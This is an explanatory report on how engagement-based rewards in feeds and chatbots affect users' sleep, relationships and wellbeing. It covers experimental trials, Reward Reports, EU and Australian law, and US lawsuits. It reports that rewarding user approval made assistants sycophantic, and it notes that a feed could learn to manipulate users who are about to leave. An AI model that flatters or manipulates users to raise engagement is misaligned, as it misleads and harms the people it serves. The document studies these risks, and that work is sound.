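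The drop in social satisfaction is modest, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory outcome. They also chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller. The satisfaction result comes from the weekly surveys, but the group without an assistant answered only the first and last surveys, so the study can't show whether the sycophantic assistant made people less satisfied than they would have been with no assistant.

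### Assistants that act like friends

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much an assistant tried to befriend people. They used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Multiplying the list by five different numbers between −1 and 1 gave five versions of the assistant, from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

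In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A developer that collects ratings after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant later. Over the month, people with the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in the future.

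The warm versions had no clear effect on emotional or social health. The difference was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) for emotional health and 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) for social health. These intervals are narrow, so a large average effect within a month is unlikely.

Kirk and colleagues also report a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed signs of dependency, which they define as wanting the assistant more while liking it less. Overall, 23% of participants fitted this pattern. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have fitted it by chance if the two were unrelated. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence than the 23%, though it is only just significant (one-sided p = 0.025), and the pattern doesn't itself measure damage to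 anyone's life.

### Trials of chatbot use

Other trials change how people use a chatbot, or whether they use one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the best-known, a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), sets out the questionnaires.

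None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the trial didn't randomise how much they used it, and lonely people may talk to it more. With about 327 people per type of voice, the trial could reliably detect differences of roughly 0.22 SD, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for people's starting scores. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one makes people lonelier.

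*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The trial found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness or human relationships, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With about 90 people per group, the trial was likely to detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or larger.

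In a week-long study from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people became less lonely whether or not they talked to a chatbot.

The observational study *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained use of the app for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts statistically, but they couldn't rule out that people whose friendships were already fading turned to the app.

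### Which studies vary the training

None of the trials that measured people's wellbeing or relationships changed what the assistant was rewarded for in training.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Duration | What they measured in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | The weight on hearts in training | Not a fixed period per person | Hearts |
| Cheng and colleagues | The assistant's replies | One session | Judgements and intentions |
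| Ibrahim and colleagues | The assistant's instructions | Three weeks | Relationships and wellbeing |
| Kirk and colleagues | The assistant's internal calculations | Four weeks | Attachment and wellbeing |
| MIT and OpenAI | Voice and topic | Four weeks | Loneliness and dependence |
| Companion or word games | Whether people used a companion | Three weeks | Loneliness and relationships |

The trials of sycophantic and warm assistants are still relevant to training, because Meta's experiment and the GPT-4o update suggest that rewarding approval makes assistants more sycophantic and warm. But the degree matters, and an assistant instructed to agree with everything may be far more sycophantic than one whose training gave hearts a weight of 0.1. A trained assistant may also pick up habits that no researcher would think to write into its instructions.

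Meta could have used the versions it already had to measure effects on users' lives, by keeping each user on the same version for a few months and surveying all three groups about their sleep, their relationships and any advice they regretted taking. Detecting an average difference of 0.05 SD between two versions would take about 6,300 people in each group. That is more than any of these trials recruited, but few for a company whose test covered millions of prompts.

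## Records, data access and legal duties

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is unusually easy to judge, because its engineers published the weight each version gave to hearts. Most operators keep such details private and may no longer have them after a few years, because staff leave, engineers overwrite old models, and companies delete logs to save space.

Suppose a regulator asks in 2029 whether a feed launched in 2027 cost people sleep. An investigator would need these records:

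| Record | Use | Why nobody can rebuild it later |
|---|---|---|
| The reward and its weights | To see what training favoured | Many different rewards could have produced the same recommendations |
| Every version of the policy, with dates | To match changes in people with changes in the feed | Retraining replaces the old version |
| Exposure logs: what each person saw, and how likely the system was to show it | To compare similar moments with and without a video | Rerunning an old model requires the same videos and user profiles |
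| Results of all experiments, including those that led to no launch | To compare randomised groups | The people have since moved on to other feeds |
| A long-term *holdout group*, meaning random users who keep the old feed | To provide a baseline after the launch | Once everyone has the new feed, no comparable group is left |

The dates of changes to a system matter, as Facebook's 63 emergency changes in 2020 show. Researchers also have to survey people at the time, because few people can remember how they slept two years ago.

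Complete exposure logs are expensive. An app with 400 million daily users who each see 400 videos would add 160 billion records a day. Keeping full logs for a random 1% of users would cut that to 1.6 billion and still cover four million people. If a feed badly harmed 2% of users, the sample would include about 80,000 of them.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues propose that operators keep such information in a *Reward Report*, a six-part document that engineers update for as long as a system runs. The last column of the table is an invented entry for Dana's app, which switches from rewarding clicks to rewarding return visits.

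| Part | What it records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the reward applies, whom to contact | Video feed; new reward from 1 March 2027 |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, what the reward includes, what staff monitor without rewarding it, known ways to fail | Old reward: clicks. New reward: days on which the user returns in the next week. Also monitored: sleep and regretted use. Expected harm: a habit of checking the app, and less sleep among late-night users |
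| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions | Users, their families and video makers; users can switch to posts from accounts they follow |
| Implementation | How engineers calculate the reward, what data they use, how often they retrain | Seven-day horizon; daily retraining; no data on sleep or other apps |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after launch, and how far to trust them | Simulation covers only clicks and visits. A random 2% of users keep the old reward for a year. Staff survey both groups about sleep after 3, 6 and 12 months |
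| System maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an early review, and a log of changes | Review every three months, or at once if late-night users sleep at least four minutes less than those on the old reward |

The four-minute trigger is based on a survey of 1,600 late-night users in each group and a standard deviation of one hour in average sleep between people. If the new reward shortens their sleep by six minutes a night, a single survey has an 83% chance of triggering a review. If it has no effect on their sleep, the chance of a needless review is about 3%. A needless review takes up only some staff time, so an operator can reasonably accept more false alarms than a scientific journal would.

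The change log is the main difference from older documentation such as *model cards*, which describe a finished model. It records what changed, when and why, so that people can still find out years later. An entry for Dana's app might read: "10 June 2027. Late-night users slept five minutes less. Visits between midnight and 5 a.m. no longer earn a reward."

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues describe four design choices that engineers should document, each with its own risk:

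- **The horizon.** A system that plans over a week needs data that connects many visits, so information may flow where people don't expect it. The white paper calls this *inappropriate flow*. A long-horizon feed could also learn to recognise when someone is about to leave and show her something to stop her.
- **The reward.** Engineers often reward something they can measure in place of what they want, which invites reward hacking. They can remove one component of the reward at a time, retrain, and see how the behaviour changes. The report should include the rewards they rejected and why.
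- **The information left out.** Engineers simplify what the system observes so that it learns faster. The white paper warns that once such a system dominates, public agencies may reorganise roads or services around whatever it measures, and calls this *regulatory capture*. That fits self-driving cars better than feeds, where the more obvious danger is that nobody records sleep.
- **Multiple agents.** Several learning systems may respond to one another, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Dana's app might have one system for the feed and another for notifications, both rewarded when she returns. Testing either one alone could miss what they do together.

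No large platform appears to have adopted Reward Reports for its own feed. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the published examples themselves, including one for the film recommender MovieLens. Meta's team helped with one for its chatbot BlenderBot 3. That report raised practical questions, such as which outputs would make the company take the bot offline and who could veto its operation.

Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason for a company to refuse to report anything about its rewards, since Pinterest and Kuaishou have published much of how theirs work and researchers know how heavily X weights replies. A company could publish what it rewards and show the exact weights only to regulators and vetted researchers. Keeping the weights from the public would also make it harder for video makers to tailor their videos to the formula.

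The objection that reports are only paperwork is harder to answer, because a company could fill in every box of the template and never run the sleep survey. The white paper describes the reports as "design receipts" that people could use in court, but that possibility gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep candid predictions of harm out of them. The reports will therefore probably be least informative where the risk is greatest, unless a law requires the company to assess the risk in writing.

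### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act contains such a requirement. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use every month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the law has no separate category for AI services. This may lead to disputes about whether the duties cover conversations such as the one about Dana's quarrel with her sister.

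Article 34 requires these companies to assess *systemic risks* every year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and companies must consider how their recommenders contribute. They must keep each assessment's supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as testing and changing their recommenders.

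Independent auditors check the companies' compliance. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the 2026 assessments and audits and points out that they don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. For example, Google now lists unhealthy relationships with chatbots as a risk, but listing the risk doesn't show how many people it affects.

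The audits also show that reporting a failure doesn't ensure that a company fixes it. Pornhub again refused to check all its users' ages, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor rejected the argument and rated its protection of minors as non-compliant for the second year in a row.

### Who can get the data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to obtain data from the largest platforms. They can ask the platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they apply to the regulator in the EU country where the company has its European base, which is Ireland for Meta, TikTok and X. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the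 data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.

The detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025. Under them, researchers can request data such as individual users' exposure histories and the results of A/B tests. Pinterest is on the EU's list, so a researcher could in principle ask how often people hid videos in the *RecoMind* test, a result the company left out of its paper.

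A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if the platform doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets. Platforms can also dispute what counts as "data", because neither the law nor the detailed rules define it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms interpret the term narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Such totals would be nearly useless for finding harm that affects only 2% of users.

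There is little public evidence on which requests for internal data have succeeded. More is known about access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Outside the EU, access has mostly worsened. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that X ended free academic access to its data in 2023 and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later.

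Article 40 lets researchers request the results of experiments a company has run, but even with better enforcement, they couldn't use it to make the company run new ones. For example, if TikTok has never compared a long-horizon ranker with a myopic one, it has no result to share.

EU law requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's data protection authorities, advise platforms not to nudge people towards the profiled feed, and not to keep collecting data to profile them while they use the non-profiled one. This protects users, but researchers comparing the two feeds may have less data on people who use the non-profiled feed. Asking volunteers in both groups for consent and logging their exposure separately would help.

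### The Commission's findings on addictive design

In February 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's design broke the law. It argued that features such as infinite scroll keep rewarding people with new content and can put them into "autopilot mode". It also said TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which would be about $11 billion if ByteDance took in the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

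In July the Commission published preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over infinite scroll and autoplay, which could lead to fines of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, *EU*, 2026). In November the EU told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can answer before a final decision. The published experiments only partly support these accusations. Allcott and colleagues found a lot of unwanted use, but neither they nor Piccardi and colleagues varied scrolling or autoplay. Meta and TikTok could easily test autoplay by switching it off for randomly chosen users and comparing their sleep and regretted use with those of other users.

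### What American lawsuits have disclosed

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over the results of experiments they never published. The best-known example is Project Mercury, which Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen, according to a court filing that Insurance Journal described. People in the study reported feeling better after a week off Facebook. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped further work and declared the findings tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, while staff privately assured its head of public policy that the findings were valid.

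Lawyers for school districts suing Meta wrote the filing, so they chose the quotations to help their case. To judge Meta's claim that the method was flawed, outside researchers would need the protocol, the number of participants and the size of the effects. The result is unsurprising, because academic deactivation studies have also found that wellbeing improves. It matters in court mainly as evidence of what Meta knew.

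Faulty redactions in Kentucky's 2024 lawsuit against TikTok revealed a test of a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. Average daily use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes to 107. According to the complaint, a project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent". TikTok said that the complaint took documents out of context. By comparison, the limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment cut use by 16%, though its participants were adult volunteers who chose their own limits.

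That test is relevant to Meta's settlement of American claims about harm to young users. In August 2026 Meta agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for teenagers, subject to court approval. The settlement doesn't establish that Meta's products harmed anyone. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. If Meta's limits are as easy to dismiss as TikTok's, they may change very little, and only Meta will have the logs needed to tell.

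### Australia's choice of default feed

On 25 November 2026 Australia's parliament passed a law that lets social media users choose what they see when they open an app. Under the plan described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users, who can keep personalised recommendations or have their default feed show only the friends and creators they follow.

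The law leaves the order of posts open, as GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains. Although some people describe the change as a move to chronological feeds, a platform could still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. The feed rules aren't in force yet. The minister still has to specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work, and the wider law has a 12-month transition period.

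If platforms send the notices in random order over several months, researchers can compare everyone who has received one with everyone who hasn't. Comparing people who switch with those who don't would repeat the selection problem of Instagram's opt-out. Suppose a quarter of people switch and gain 0.05 SD in wellbeing. The groups would then differ by only 0.0125 SD, and detecting that would take about 100,000 people per group. Surveying that many would be hard, but late-night use would be easy to compare from the logs.

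The Australian law also creates a wider duty to address foreseeable risks of serious harm, which covers games and chatbots as well as feeds. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that companies must assess their risks in writing every year and flag major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. These requirements are close to a compulsory Reward Report, though they don't cover the reward itself. The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that users can also sue platforms.

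### What each side has to prove

The same study can be strong evidence in one setting and weak evidence in another.

| Setting | What someone has to show | What studies can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific journal | An effect that chance would rarely produce | Average effects from randomised groups |
| European Commission | That a company failed to assess a systemic risk properly or to reduce it | Evidence that a risk is plausible, and that the company did or didn't measure it |
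| Australian regulator | That a company failed to address a foreseeable risk of serious harm | Earlier findings that made the harm foreseeable |
| American civil court | That the product more likely than not caused this person's injury | The chance that it did, usually within wide limits |

A company that never measured its users' sleep may have failed in its duty under European law to assess risks. But a person who sues that company may lose because nobody has the data to show that the feed kept her awake.

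Even a perfect experiment may not settle an individual's case. Let p_A be the share of people who sleep badly on feed A, and p_B the share who do so on feed B. Among those who sleep badly on feed A, the share who would have slept well on feed B is at least:

(p_A − p_B) / p_A

In the earlier example, 54% of late-night users slept badly on feed A and 38% on feed B. For a user who slept badly on feed A, the probability that the feed caused it is between 30% (16/54) and 100%. If she sued, the experiment alone couldn't show whether feed A had more likely than not caused her bad sleep.

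The minimum rises above 50% only if the bad outcome is more than twice as common on feed A. Some American courts use this doubling of risk as a rule of thumb. In the British survey of 14-year-olds, the ratio for depressive symptoms among girls was 2.65, which would give a minimum of 62%. But that assumes social media caused the whole difference between heavy and light users, which the survey can't show.

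Evidence about the person can narrow the range. If Dana's logs show that her late-night use began the week feed A launched, and a sleep tracker shows worse sleep from then on, her case is stronger than that of a user who had slept badly for years. But she may also have started a stressful job that week. An operator could offer better evidence if it had switched her between the two feeds at random, but few operators would keep such records for someone who might sue them.
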